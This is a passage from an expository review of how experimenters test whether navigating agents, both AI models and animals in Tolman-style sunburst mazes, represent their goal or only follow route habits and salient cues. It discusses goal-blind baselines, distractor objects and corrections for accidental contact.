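Imitation learning can also teach an agent route habits, because an expert's routes have regularities. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) measured how well an agent could perform using those regularities. They trained versions of published models for several tasks, replacing the camera images, the language input or both with zeros. Every version still received the agent's previous action and information about which actions were possible, such as whether a wall blocked the way forward.

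In the Room-to-Room task, an agent follows a written route through scans of real houses. In unseen houses, an agent given neither images nor instructions reached the destination in 17.1% of episodes, compared with 19.6% for the full model. An agent given instructions but no images did best, at 22.1%, but it still had information about the goal because the instructions describe the way to the destination.

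The training routes explain much of this. In these routes, certain actions tend to follow others, so an agent can memorise simple rules such as not turning left immediately after turning right, or going forward an average number of steps. The benchmark's original baseline uses no learning and relies almost entirely on forward bias. It picks a random direction and makes up to five forward moves, turning right when it cannot go forward. It succeeded in 16.3% of episodes in unseen houses, only 3.3 percentage points below the full model.

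Short routes make such habits more useful. In a task where the agent must approach the object a question is about, Thomason and colleagues started agents 10, 30 or 50 actions away. From 10 actions away, an agent given only its previous actions finished an average of 0.89 metres from the target, closer than the full model's 0.97 metres. From 50 actions away, it finished 9.56 metres from the target, compared with 8.83 for the full model. If a test has many nearby goals, habit may therefore account for most of a score that was meant to measure navigation.

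But these habits didn't work equally well in every environment. In simulated kitchens, an agent had to approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave, depending on the question. In kitchens from training, the full model succeeded 77.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for an agent that saw the kitchen but not the question. If the targets were equally common, an agent that always approached one of the three objects without knowing the target would succeed about a third of the time. The agent that didn't see the question may therefore have learned only to find likely objects.

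The training method also mattered. The Room-to-Room scores above come from teacher forcing, a form of imitation learning that moves the agent along the expert's route whatever it predicts, so it never experiences the consequences of a mistake. Under student forcing, the agent follows its own choices during training and learns which action would have put it on the shortest path. The full model then reached 21.8% in unseen houses, while the agent with only its previous actions fell to 3.2% and the one with images but no instructions reached 13.3%. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the additional exploration and training helped the full model connect images with instructions. The deprived agents' advantage therefore came partly from how the full model had been trained.

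### Following walls toward a known point

An agent that follows walls may still have a goal. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without cameras to reach a point in a simulated copy of a real building. At every step, the agents received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, but no information about walls or furniture.

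In buildings they had never entered, these agents stopped within 0.2 metres of the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9%. They spent most of their time near walls, even though training rewarded them for arriving quickly. Wijmans and colleagues suggested this was because a blind agent can find obstacles only by bumping into them and cannot already know where they are in an unfamiliar building.

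To test whether not knowing the building mattered, they trained agents of the same design in a single building with one consistent set of coordinates. These agents learned the shortest paths, with an SPL of 99% during training, and did not follow walls, but they failed completely in other buildings. A habit that looks like indifference to the goal can therefore be a sensible way to reach it when the agent does not know the layout.

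The wall-following agents were also more efficient than the Bug algorithm, a well-known hand-written rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets. Wijmans and colleagues gave the algorithm an advantage by specifying which way to turn at each wall. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was only 46%.

The agents' memory explains part of the difference. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving as the experimenters extended the memory, up to about 1,000 past steps. Although the agents had no collision sensor, a simple classifier could use the memory to detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A separate network could reconstruct a rough floor plan from the memory. The plan overlapped with the true one by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had moved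 along the same path.

Wijmans and colleagues then gave one agent's final memory to a second agent and sent it on the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts that skipped many of the first one's detours, and its SPL was 85.0%. Part of that improvement comes from the choice of episodes, since the second agent attempted only journeys that the first had completed. Its advantage over a second agent that started with an empty memory, which is the fairer comparison, was about 13 percentage points.

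The transferred memory was just as useful for the journey back from the goal to the start, which suggests that it held knowledge of the building and that the destination came from the coordinates. The evidence that the coordinates guided these agents is behavioural. The coordinates changed from episode to episode, and the agents usually went to the location specified.

The memory results may not extend to agents that can see. When Wijmans and colleagues tried to reconstruct floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera, the trained network did slightly worse than an untrained one on the overlap measure but better on another. They suspect that agents are more likely to learn to build maps when the task has no easier solution.

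### Building a goal-blind baseline and reading the gap

To build a goal-blind baseline, an experimenter first lists every input that could give the agent information about the goal. Instructions, coordinates and goal photographs are obvious, but other sources are easier to miss. The blind agents above also received their distance from the goal once they were within half a metre, which they could use to stop without ever using the coordinates to choose a direction. Dhiman and colleagues' network received its previous reward as an input, which indicated when it had just touched the goal.

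The experimenter then blanks all these inputs and trains the same network from scratch. Blanking them only at test time would be easier, but the agent might then fail just because it had never seen blank inputs. This baseline needs the same episodes, step limit and stopping rule as the full agent. The comparison should also include simple hand-coded habits, because a trained network may not find the best habit available.

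*Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019) used both kinds of baseline, networks with inputs removed and a hand-written rule. The full agent reads the name of a target object and a conversation between two people looking for it, and is scored on how many metres closer it gets to the goal. In houses from training, it gained 5.92 metres, while an agent that saw the house but read nothing, not even the target's name, gained 5.72. In unseen test houses, the full agent gained 2.35 metres and the agent without text gained 1.74, so about three-quarters of the full agent's progress was possible without knowing what to look for. A network with neither images nor text gained only 0.52 metres in the unseen houses, while an agent that followed the rule of picking a random heading and walking forward gained 0.83, so the network's score alone would have understated what an agent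 with no inputs could do.

In the campus test, Zheng and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B and several simple policies on the same 150 episodes. The forward-biased policy moves forward half the time and otherwise acts at random. The image-matching policy chooses the action that makes its view most similar to the goal photograph, as measured by a standard image-recognition network.

| Policy | Stops within 5 m of the goal | Passes within 5 m of the goal | Final distance from the goal |
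|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7% | 1.3% | 14.88 m |
| Forward-biased | 2.7% | 5.3% | 15.82 m |
| Image matching | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.97 m |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36.7% | 39.3% | 9.44 m |
| Shortest path | 100% | 100% | 1.03 m |

Forward bias raised the number of successes from one to only four in 150 episodes compared with random movement. It also left the agent farther from the goal on average, so the habit helped only when the goal happened to lie ahead. Neither policy uses information about the goal. Image matching does, through the photograph, and is closer to cue approach than to a route habit.

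The gap between Qwen3.5-27B and the forward-biased policy is 34 percentage points. Let $s$ be the agent's score, $b$ the score of the best goal-blind policy the experimenters tried, and $b^*$ the highest score any goal-blind policy could reach. Only $s-b^*$ must come from information about the goal. Apart from sampling error, $b$ cannot exceed $b^*$, so the measured gap $s-b$ may overstate that contribution but cannot understate it.

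On the campus, the overstatement could be large. One of the seven available actions is stopping, which ends the episode. If the random policy chose among them equally, its episodes would last only seven actions on average, too few to explore much. A wall follower or a policy that kept to the paths might do better. The most informative baseline would be Qwen3.5-27B itself without the goal photograph, because it would keep the model's skill at moving around. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar control for their written questions by removing all the images, but their navigation baselines are the simple policies in the table.

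Distance to the goal also complicates the comparison. Across all 1,500 episodes, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 59.5% of the time when the goal was 5 to 10 metres away and 17.4% when it was 20 to 25 metres away. An agent that only followed a habit should also do best at short range, where a few steps in roughly the right direction are enough. Reporting the baseline separately for each range would show whether Qwen3.5-27B keeps its lead at longer distances, where success by luck is less likely.

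A small gap between an agent's score and a wall follower's doesn't show that the agent ignores its goal. In a loop-free maze of 64 squares with a limit of 200 steps, the wall follower scores 100%, so even an agent that represents the goal perfectly can't score higher. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs a tighter step limit or a measure of path length.

A large gap between normal and baseline performance rules out a habit that ignores the goal entirely, but the agent may still only be approaching a cue. If the goal is always a yellow block, a policy of approaching yellow objects performs just as well when the experimenter withholds the instruction. The baseline must hide the block too, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin in their platform game. A gap then shows that the agent responds to the block, but not whether it does so because the block is its goal or because the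 block is yellow.

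## The same two confounds in animal shortcut experiments

Psychologists encountered both heuristics in the 1940s, when they tried to show that a rat in a maze knows where the food is. A rat that runs a familiar route to food may have learned only a series of turns, so experimenters blocked the route and watched where the rat went instead.

### The sunburst maze

In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946), Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats on a raised maze that began at a round table. From the middle of the table, the route ran about 30 inches straight ahead through a walled alley, 18 inches to the left, 18 inches ahead and then 60 inches to the right, where the food was. The only lamp in the room stood 6 inches behind the food box and shone down this last stretch. Each rat ran the whole route five times before the test.

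For the test, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the rest of the route and attached 18 straight paths to the table, fanning out at 10-degree intervals. Path 1 pointed directly to the right, path 6 pointed toward where the food had been, and paths 9 and 10 were closest to the blocked alley. The six leftmost paths were short because the room was too small, and the results leave them out. Each rat had six minutes to choose a path, and its choice counted only if it ran to the end.

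Three rats made no choice. Of the other 53 rats, 19 (36%) took path 6, nine (17%) took path 1, and only 9% took path 9 or 10. An even spread over the 12 long paths would have put four or five rats on each.

According to the stimulus-response theories of the time, a rat learns to make certain movements when it meets certain stimuli. If so, a rat whose route is blocked should take the path most like it, here path 9 or 10. No rat had run down path 6 before, so past rewards could not have strengthened the habit of taking it. Tolman and colleagues concluded that these rats had learned where the food was, independently of the route to it.

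They also changed their definition of "expecting food at a place" to fit this test. In Tolman's earlier work, a rat counted as expecting food at a place if it ran down its trained path, but they now admitted that this was only a response tendency. Under the new definition, the rat must take the path that points directly to the place when its usual path is blocked. In 1948, Tolman called this kind of knowledge a cognitive map. The test concerns only the goal's location, since the experimenters never changed what the rats were looking for.

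### The lamp behind the food

A rat could also choose path 6 without a map, by heading for the lamp. As the only light in the room, the lamp had high stimulus salience. It may also have had high learned salience, because the rats had run toward it on the last stretch of every training run.

Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection. In training, the rats faced the lamp head-on, but on path 6 its light reached them at an angle of 50 degrees. They argued that if the rats had generalised from one angle to the other, they should also have taken path 5 (40 degrees) or path 7 (60 degrees), but only five rats took either. They added that the training route required three turns, while path 6 was straight. They accepted that the rats needed the lamp, but argued that it served as a landmark for where the food had been.

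The neighbouring paths also give a reason to doubt that the rats used a map. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, recounts Gentry, Brown and Kaplan's 1947 argument that paths 5 and 7 also led close to the food, so rats using a map should have clustered around path 6. The far ends of neighbouring paths were only about 16 inches apart, and the paths looked alike. Either the rats could distinguish them remarkably well, or the peak at path 6 was partly luck.

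Gentry and colleagues also repeated the experiment, changing only the length of the short paths. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5% took path 9 or 10. Paths 9 and 10 remained the most popular when the experimenters moved the lamp to the left side for the test, or used a much brighter bulb throughout. In 1958, Birch and Korn also found that rats preferred the paths near the alley wherever the lamp stood. But when they gave the rats 20 more training runs and then moved the lamp to the left, every rat that completed a choice took a path to the left of the alley. The rats still entered the paths near the alley most often, but the change suggests that the lamp gained influence with training, as one would expect of learned salience.

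Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, built the same maze in virtual reality and tested 60 people in three groups of 20. They wore headsets and searched for a packet of crisps. They walked the training route seven times, then took one test with the route blocked and 18 new corridors open. Two groups trained with a bright lamp visible above the walls behind the goal. For one of these groups, the experimenters moved the lamp to the opposite side in the test. The third group never saw a lamp.

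The table gives directions in degrees anticlockwise from path 1, so path 6 is at 50 degrees and the blocked corridor at 90.

| Group | Lamp in training | Lamp in test | Median direction chosen | Average error in pointing to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Light | behind the goal | behind the goal | 55° | 33.4° |
| Ambient | none | none | 80° | 32.4° |
| Light-Shifted | behind the goal | opposite side | 80° | 26.3° |

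People who had the lamp in both phases chose directions significantly closer to the goal than people who never saw it. According to Kim's figures, four of the 20 people with the lamp took path 6, compared with one of 20 without it. Tolman's landmark explanation doesn't easily explain this difference, because everyone entered the round chamber from the same corridor, so people with a map could have oriented themselves without a lamp.

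But only three of the 20 people in the Light-Shifted group took the path that led to the lamp's new position, so the group was not simply walking toward the light. Most of them chose as if there were no lamp. Wilson and Wilson suggest that moving the lamp changed the scene enough to disrupt what people had learned about the goal's direction. They still consider approach to the lamp the main source of the shortcuts in the Light-Light group.

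The participants also knew more about the maze than their choices showed. All three groups had a fair idea of where the goal was, since their average pointing errors were below the 90 degrees expected from random pointing. Afterwards, most participants drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze. Many drew the last corridor too short, which put the goal too far to the left, and their choices of path erred in the same direction. But the quality of a person's plan was almost unrelated to the path that person chose, which is evidence against a distorted map as the explanation. Wilson and Wilson suspect that people worked out the plan only when asked for it.

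A later study, *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices* (2023), tested whether people without a lamp simply had too little to orient by. One experiment added distant boundary cues to a virtual sunburst maze, and another gave people better information about their own movement. Participants still either followed the learned route or used the lamp as a beacon.

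### Rats that had learned to turn right

Removing the lamp does not rule out a route habit. In *A reinvestigation of cognitive maps*, Young, Greenberg and Paton (1967) eliminated visual cues by lighting the maze from inside, sealing it so that the rats could not see out, and carrying the rats to it in an opaque box. The rats still tended to take the paths on the right, in the general direction of the food. Cue approach could not explain this result, which at first seemed to support Tolman.

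But the training route went left, right and right again, so the rats had practised more right turns than left, and the last turn before the food was to the right. Young and colleagues trained another group on a route with a short extra stretch to the left just before the food, so that it had two turns each way and ended with a left turn. The added stretch was short enough that the food was still to the right of the table. A rat that knew where the food was should have kept preferring the right-hand paths, but this group showed no such preference.

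The first group's choices therefore probably came from a habit of turning right. The experiment does not show which habit, because balancing the turns also changed the final turn. The longer route may also have been harder to learn, so the rats might have lost track of the food rather than lost a habit. Kim considers another possible reply from Tolman, that a sealed maze favours learning turns because the rats have little to go by except their own movements.

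Another route habit would take the rats down the paths beside the blocked alley. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 sunburst experiments from 13 studies and classified each by the path its subjects chose most often, provided they chose it more often than chance. The paths next to the training route came first in 32% of experiments and the shortcut in 17%, while 26% showed no preference. In only 6% did a visual cue such as a lamp guide the choices. (When the lamp stands at the goal, approaching it and taking the shortcut lead to the same path, so this category probably misses some cue approach.)

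Neither a plan to rejoin the old route beyond the block nor a simple habit of repeating the route's first turn explains the preference for adjacent paths. Duvelle and Grieves found that subjects did not favour the adjacent path more likely to meet the old route, or the one on the side of the first turn.

Untrained rats have never run to the food, so they serve as an approximate goal-blind baseline. In one of Gentry's experiments, they also preferred the adjacent paths, but not when the experimenters had removed the training route. The layout of the maze may therefore attract rats to the middle before they have learned anything.

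Neither the lamp nor a turning habit fully explains why Tolman's rats did so well. Some replications kept the lamp and copied the training closely, yet found no shortcuts. Duvelle and Grieves consider several other unusual features of the original experiment, including its specially bred rats and their 18 days of practice in a different maze, and conclude that none explains the difference. The difficulty of repeating the result is another reason to doubt it, besides the lamp.

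### Bennett's challenge

In 1996, Bennett extended these doubts to shortcut experiments in general. His review covered insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans. Following Tolman and later writers, he defined a cognitive map as a memory of landmarks that lets an animal take new shortcuts. He argued that a shortcut is evidence of such a map only if the experimenter can rule out three simpler explanations.

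First, the route may not be new, since an animal that has lived in an area for months may have taken it before anyone was watching. Second, the animal may recognise familiar landmarks from a new angle, walk straight toward them and then find the goal in its usual way. In Bennett's example, chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide food around a familiar enclosure and later went directly to the food instead of retracing the experimenter's route. They could have done this by heading for landmarks near each hiding place.

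The third explanation is path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its own movements and adds them up. In Tolman's maze, the sum is easy to work out. From the middle of the table, the training route goes 30 inches ahead, 18 left, 18 ahead and 60 right, which adds up to 48 inches ahead and 42 to the right. The direct line to the food therefore points

$$\arctan\left(\frac{42}{48}\right) \approx 41^\circ$$

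to the right of straight ahead, and path 6 points 40 degrees to the right. A rat that remembered this total could have picked the shortcut without any memory of landmarks.

Bennett found no study of any species that ruled out both landmark recognition and path integration, even assuming that every route was new. Kim notes that Bennett concluded researchers should stop using the term "cognitive map".

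His alternatives matter to different degrees for whether an animal represents its goal. A rat that heads for a lamp may have no record of where the food is, whereas a rat that uses path integration remembers the food's distance and direction, and altering that memory would send it somewhere else. Path integration is thus an alternative to a map of landmarks, but it still relies on a record of where the goal is.

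### Bees and bats

Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) offered one reply in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, a study of honeybees they had caught and released somewhere else. Such a bee often first flies in the compass direction it was following before its capture, which now leads it the wrong way, then corrects its course and flies more or less directly to its goal. The researchers also shifted the bees' internal clocks. Bees must allow for the time of day when they use the sun as a compass, so a wrong clock gives them wrong directions. If the bees had relied only on remembered sun-compass directions, the shift should have misled them even after they noticed their mistake.

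This largely answers the objection about path integration. When a bee is carried to a new place, its running total is out of date, which would explain why it first flies in the wrong direction. Something else must then correct its course. The answer on landmarks is less complete. Freie Universität Berlin's *Maps in Their Heads* (2014) describes the bees as orienting by the spatial arrangement of landmarks, which they fit into their sun compass. Critics objected that the view from the release point could have set the bees' course, and defenders replied that bees rely far more on extended landmarks on the ground than on the panorama. Both sides therefore explain the flights by familiar landmarks, but they disagree about whether the bees combine these into a map, and a direct flight alone cannot settle that.

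The evidence that animals take novel shortcuts is stronger for fruit bats. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) describes a study in which Harten and colleagues attached GPS devices to 22 young Egyptian fruit bats before the bats first left their roost, then recorded every foraging flight for several months. This let the experimenters check each straight flight against the bat's entire flight history. Many bats flew directly between two parts of their home range along routes they had never taken before.

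Many of these flights neither began nor ended at the roost, so Miller thinks path integration probably did not guide them. The experimenters also released bats at sites the bats had never visited, and the bats often flew home in straight lines. Because they had been carried to the site, they had no outward flight whose movements they could add up.

Landmarks are still the study's weak point. Harten and colleagues flew a drone along the bats' routes, up to the heights the bats commonly reached, to check what the bats could have seen. Miller finds the data compelling but accepts that the bats could have used beacons visible from far away for some flights. The study therefore meets Bennett's requirement that the route be new and largely meets the requirement to rule out path integration, but it only partly rules out landmarks.

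### Controls that the dispute produced

Removing a cue and moving it are different controls. If an animal fails once the lamp is gone, it may have been approaching the lamp or using it to work out where it was. Moving the lamp separates it from the goal's old place, so the animal's choice can show which of the two it follows. If it follows neither, as most people in the Light-Shifted group did, the result is hard to interpret. A better design removes any cue at the goal but leaves other landmarks around the room, so an animal with a map can still orient itself. Other experimenters stretch a whole array of landmarks to test whether the animal uses the relations between them.

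Experimenters also have to check for cues they didn't intend to provide. Tolman and colleagues turned the table between rats to prevent them from tracking one another, but left the paths where they were, so scent on a path could have guided later rats. Duvelle and Grieves describe later studies that turned the paths as well, or took the maze apart and washed it every day. They also recount an experiment from Tolman's laboratory, a year after the sunburst study, in which rats in a different maze oriented by their home cages in the same room. The rats' performance changed dramatically when the experimenter removed the cages.

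To control for route habits, experimenters can balance the number of turns in training and start the animal from a new place. They should also vary the last turn separately, which Young and colleagues did not do. Starting from a new place makes the old series of turns lead somewhere else, but it tests goal knowledge only if the animal can tell where it is. Untrained animals should also run the test, because only their choices show how much of a preference comes from the maze itself.

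Researchers also need to fix the scoring rule in advance. Eight of Tolman's rats first ran down one of the short paths on the left, and the experimenters let them choose again. Four of them then took path 1, so second choices make up nearly half of the second-largest group in the results.

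## Adding distractor objects: what they can and cannot rule out

A distractor is an object that is not the goal. Adding one to a maze with a single object gives the agent a choice of what to approach.

Under the scoring rule for cue approach, an agent adds up feature weights and goes to distractor $d$ instead of goal $g$ when $V(d) > V(g)$, so each distractor it passes over establishes one inequality. If the goal is a red cross and the agent chooses it over a red ring, the weight of red cancels out and we learn only that $c_{\text{cross}} > c_{\text{ring}}$. If it also chooses the red cross over a blue cross, we learn that $c_{\text{red}} > c_{\text{blue}}$. Adding the two inequalities gives $V(\text{red cross}) > V(\text{blue ring})$, so we would learn nothing new by testing such an agent with a blue ring. If the goal always looks the same, some set of weights will explain the agent's choices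 no matter how many distractors it passes over, so distractors can rule out particular cues but not cue approach itself.

### Four kinds of distractor

A distractor's resemblance to the goal determines which cue it can rule out. A second object that shares none of the goal's features and is no more conspicuous mainly tests for route habits. An agent that follows the right-hand wall touches whichever object comes first along that wall, so over many mazes with random positions, it reaches the goal first about half the time. An agent that approaches yellow and an agent that represents the goal will both go to a yellow goal nearly every time, so this distractor can't distinguish them.

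A distractor that stands out more than the goal tests whether an agent is following stimulus salience. If the goal is a small red cross and the distractor is a large, bright green disc, an agent drawn to whatever contrasts with the scene will go to the disc. An agent that has learned to value red or crosses will go to the cross, so passing this test does not rule out learned salience.

Distractors from the same category as the goal show how specific the agent's cue is. An agent asked for the red mug in a room that also has a blue one must use colour to tell them apart, whereas an agent that approaches anything mug-shaped will go to whichever mug it finds first.

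The last kind of distractor looks useful but is not, such as a key in a maze without doors. In other mazes, an agent that represents its goal might have a good reason to fetch a key, because that is sometimes the only way to reach the goal. It should leave the key alone when nothing is locked and the detour adds steps.

| Distractor | Cue approach | Route habit | Goal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any second object | goes to the goal | touches whichever object is first on its route | goes to the goal |
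| One that stands out more | goes to the distractor if stimulus salience sets the weights | same as above | goes to the goal |
| One of the goal's category | goes to either, unless the cue includes what distinguishes them | same as above | goes to the object described |
| One that looks useful | makes a detour if training gave such objects value | touches it only if it is on the route | makes no detour, but may collect it if that costs nothing |

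The last column applies only if the agent can tell the objects apart. An agent that represents the red mug as its goal but mistakes brown for red in poor light will go to the wrong mug.

### Distractors in training can teach a finer cue

An obvious remedy for cue approach is to put distractors in the training mazes, so that an agent loses reward when it heads for the wrong object. This changes what the agent learns, but perhaps only by refining the cue. If every training maze contains a red cross as the goal and a red ring as the distractor, the agent cannot use redness to choose between them and must rely on shape. It may then give red no weight and choose at random between a red cross and a blue cross.

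Adding blue crosses to the training mazes fixes that failure. The agent can now give a weight of 1 to red, 1 to the cross shape, and 0 to every other feature, so the goal scores 2 and every distractor scores 1 or less. This agent passes all tests with distractors from training and many tests with new ones, but it still has no separate state that could be changed to make it pursue something else.

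A designer can make the problem impossible for a rule that only adds weights. Suppose the goal is a red cross in half the mazes and a blue ring in the other half, while the distractors are always a red ring and a blue cross. Choosing the red cross over the red ring requires $c_{\text{cross}} > c_{\text{ring}}$, and choosing the blue ring over the blue cross requires $c_{\text{ring}} > c_{\text{cross}}$. No weights satisfy both, but a network could learn "red cross" and "blue ring" as single features and give each a high weight, as some of Brown and Young's agents may have done.

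A fixed set of salience weights, no matter how finely it distinguishes between objects, can't succeed in both of two episodes that have the same scene but different goals. Creating such a pair requires changing the instruction rather than adding another object.

### Correcting for accidental contact

Experimenters usually infer an agent's target from the object it touches first. But an agent may walk over one object on its way to another. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* measured how often this happens by making one object invisible, and found a rate of about 20%.

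Let $a$ be this contact rate, $p$ the share of runs in which the agent seeks object A, and $q$ the share in which it touches A first. If it seeks object B in all the other runs, then

$$q = (1-a)\,p + a\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-a}{1-2a}$$

Suppose the agent touches A first in 65% of runs and the contact rate is 20%. If $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent sought A, then $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.65$, which simplifies to $0.6p = 0.45$, so $p$ is 75%. The raw 65% understates the preference because even an agent that always seeks A would touch it first in only 80% of runs.

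The correction also increases chance variation. In 100 runs, an observed 65% has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6 raises this to about 8 points, so the corrected 75% is a rough estimate.

The contact rate may also differ between the two objects. If A is usually near the middle of the maze, an agent seeking B might touch A first in 30% of runs, while an agent seeking A still touches B first in 20%. The equation becomes $0.8p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.65$, and $p$ falls to 70%.

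A more serious problem is the assumption that the agent always seeks one of the two objects. Suppose an agent seeks A in half its runs and touches A first in 80% of those. In the other half, it follows a route habit and touches either object first equally often. It then touches A first in $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ of all its runs. This agent never seeks B, but its 65% is also what we would expect from an agent that seeks A three times as often as B. Path lengths could help distinguish the two, because an agent that wanders takes longer to arrive.

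In a maze without loops, a distractor may lie on the only route to the goal, so any successful agent must touch it first. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* avoided this by generating mazes without dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. In mazes with dead ends, an experimenter can remove the distractor and count how often the agent crosses the empty square.

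### A key with nothing to unlock

Arghal and colleagues included a useful-looking distractor in their behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as rows of symbols, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and chose one move at a time.

Before adding any objects, Arghal and colleagues checked whether the model depended on the particular arrangement of each grid. They generated 300 grids, ranging from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 and from completely open to maze-like, and made four altered versions of each: a mirror image, a 90-degree rotation, one with the start and goal swapped, and one with the rows and columns exchanged. All four changes preserve grid size, wall density and shortest path length. None made a statistically significant difference to the model's success rate or to the share of its moves that were optimal.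 The researchers conclude that task-relevant information drives the model's behaviour, rather than incidental properties of the grids.

Matching average scores on original and mirrored grids are weaker evidence against route habits than they seem. If the grid generator has no preferred direction, the mirror image of a grid is just another grid it could have produced. An agent with a strong habit of turning right would do badly on some of the originals and on the mirror images of others, so the averages would agree. Finding such a habit would require measuring how far scores differ within each pair, or using grids in which the goal always lies on the same side. The changes also do not alter the goal's symbol, so an agent that heads for the letter G would pass as well.

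Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In one kind of grid, the key opened a door that blocked the way to the goal. In a second kind, they removed the door, which made the key useless. A third kind had two equally short routes to the goal with a useless key on one of them, and they paired each of these grids with a copy that had no key. They ran 100 trials of each of the first two kinds and 100 pairs of the third, with a limit of 30 moves.

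| Grid | Success rate | Optimal moves | Runs in which the model collected the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key opens a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the key is an effective distractor even when the model does not collect it. They suggest that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, may compete with the goal in the prompt. This is plausible, since Langosco and colleagues had earlier reported goal misgeneralisation in a task with keys and chests, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

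The 75% comes from a small number of moves, since only 2.8% of moves in these grids were non-optimal on average. If a typical run took ten moves, 100 runs would contain roughly 28 non-optimal moves, about 21 of them toward the key. Those moves are also unlikely to be independent. Accuracy varied widely between runs, which suggests that a few runs contained most of the errors. One failed run could last 30 moves.

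Many wrong moves could also be toward the key by chance alone. If the goal is due north and the key is to the south-east, two of the three wrong directions (south and east) bring the agent closer to the key, so an agent choosing among the three at random would move toward it 67% of the time. If the key were to the north-east, the figure would be only 33%. In a corridor with the goal ahead and the key behind, every wrong move is toward the key. Arghal and colleagues give no chance level for their grids, so we cannot tell how far above chance 75% is.

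The 17% also needs a baseline, because the model could have collected the key without any attraction to it if the key sometimes lay on a shortest path. Counting how often the model crossed the same square with no key there would provide that baseline, but only the two-route test included matched grids without a key.

The prompt may partly explain why the model went to the key. It described keys as able to unlock doors and emphasized that the model must collect the key before opening one. A model that applied this advice too broadly would sometimes fetch a key in a grid without a door, regardless of what it had learned about keys from games. Running the same grids with the symbol described as an ornament would help separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of what the model had already learned.

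In the two-route grids, collecting the key took no extra steps, so an agent that represented its goal perfectly could do it every time. The 67.3% collection rate is further above half than chance would be likely to produce in about 100 runs. But it shows attraction to the key only if the model had no prior preference for that route, and Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the model took the same route without the key. They do report that paths with and without the key overlapped by only 65.6% on average, but the model's choices were partly random, so two runs without a key would also differ. If the two routes shared 30% of their squares, two runs that each picked a route by coin flip would overlap by 65% on average.

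Success dropped by about 4 points, from 75.5% to 71.4%. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so the drop could easily be chance. The share of optimal moves rose slightly when the key was present.

The contrast between the first two kinds of grid is more informative. The model collected the key in every run when a door blocked the way and left it alone in 83% of runs when there was no door. An agent that approached keys regardless would have collected it in both, and one with a fixed route habit would have struggled to complete the sequence of key, door and goal. The model's treatment of the key depended on whether the key helped it reach the goal. But a rule such as "if there is a door, visit the key first, then go to G" would produce the same contrast, and the goal was always the letter G.

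### One object among several of its kind

For household robots, the usual distractor is another object of the same category. *CoWs on PASTURE* (Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early benchmark that tests robots with and without such distractors. It uses 15 simulated rooms and describes targets by size, colour and material, as in "small, red apple". A modified version of each room contains two visually distinct objects of every category, so a robot looking for the red apple may come across a green one.

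The robots had no training in navigation. They explored until an image-recognition model detected the described object, then planned a path to it. With the best-performing detector, they found the object in 26.4% of 360 runs without distractors and 19.4% with them. Success also fell for targets described by their location.

It is tempting to read the 7-point drop as a measure of how often the robots ignored the adjectives. To see whether it is, suppose a robot ignores them completely and stops at the first apple it finds. If some rooms are easy to search and others impossible, it still finds an apple in 26.4% of runs, but the right one in only half of those, or 13.2%. If instead it has an independent 26.4% chance of finding each apple, it succeeds whenever it finds only the right one and half the time when it could find both:

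$$0.264 \times 0.736 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.264^2 \approx 0.229$$

A robot that ignores the adjectives could therefore score from about 13% to 23%, and the actual score of 19.4% falls in this range. We cannot tell from the success rates alone whether the adjectives helped the robots choose.

Gadre and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. With distractors present, a larger share occurred because the detector failed to respond when the target was in view. They take this as evidence that such detectors make poor use of descriptive words. None of their three failure categories is specifically for stopping at the wrong apple, the outcome that matters most for detecting cue approach.

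*Zero-shot Object Navigation with Vision-Language Models Reasoning* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more capable system, with an added step that turns the scene into words and asks the language model GPT-3.5 whether the object matches the description. Its success on PASTURE's appearance descriptions fell from 35.0% without distractors to 21.9% with them, a larger drop than that of the earlier robots. By the same calculation, a system that ignores the adjectives would score between 17.5% and 28.9% with distractors, so this result is also inconclusive.

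PASTURE also includes an extreme case of a distractor that stands out more than the goal. The robot looks for a hidden object, such as a mug under the bed, while another mug is in plain view. Adding the visible object lowered the success rate of robots with the best detector from 19.2% to 14.4%. The success rate of Wen and colleagues' system rose from 22.8% to 26.4%, a change small enough to be chance. An agent that went to any mug it saw should have done worse, but these robots often failed to find hidden objects even without distractors.

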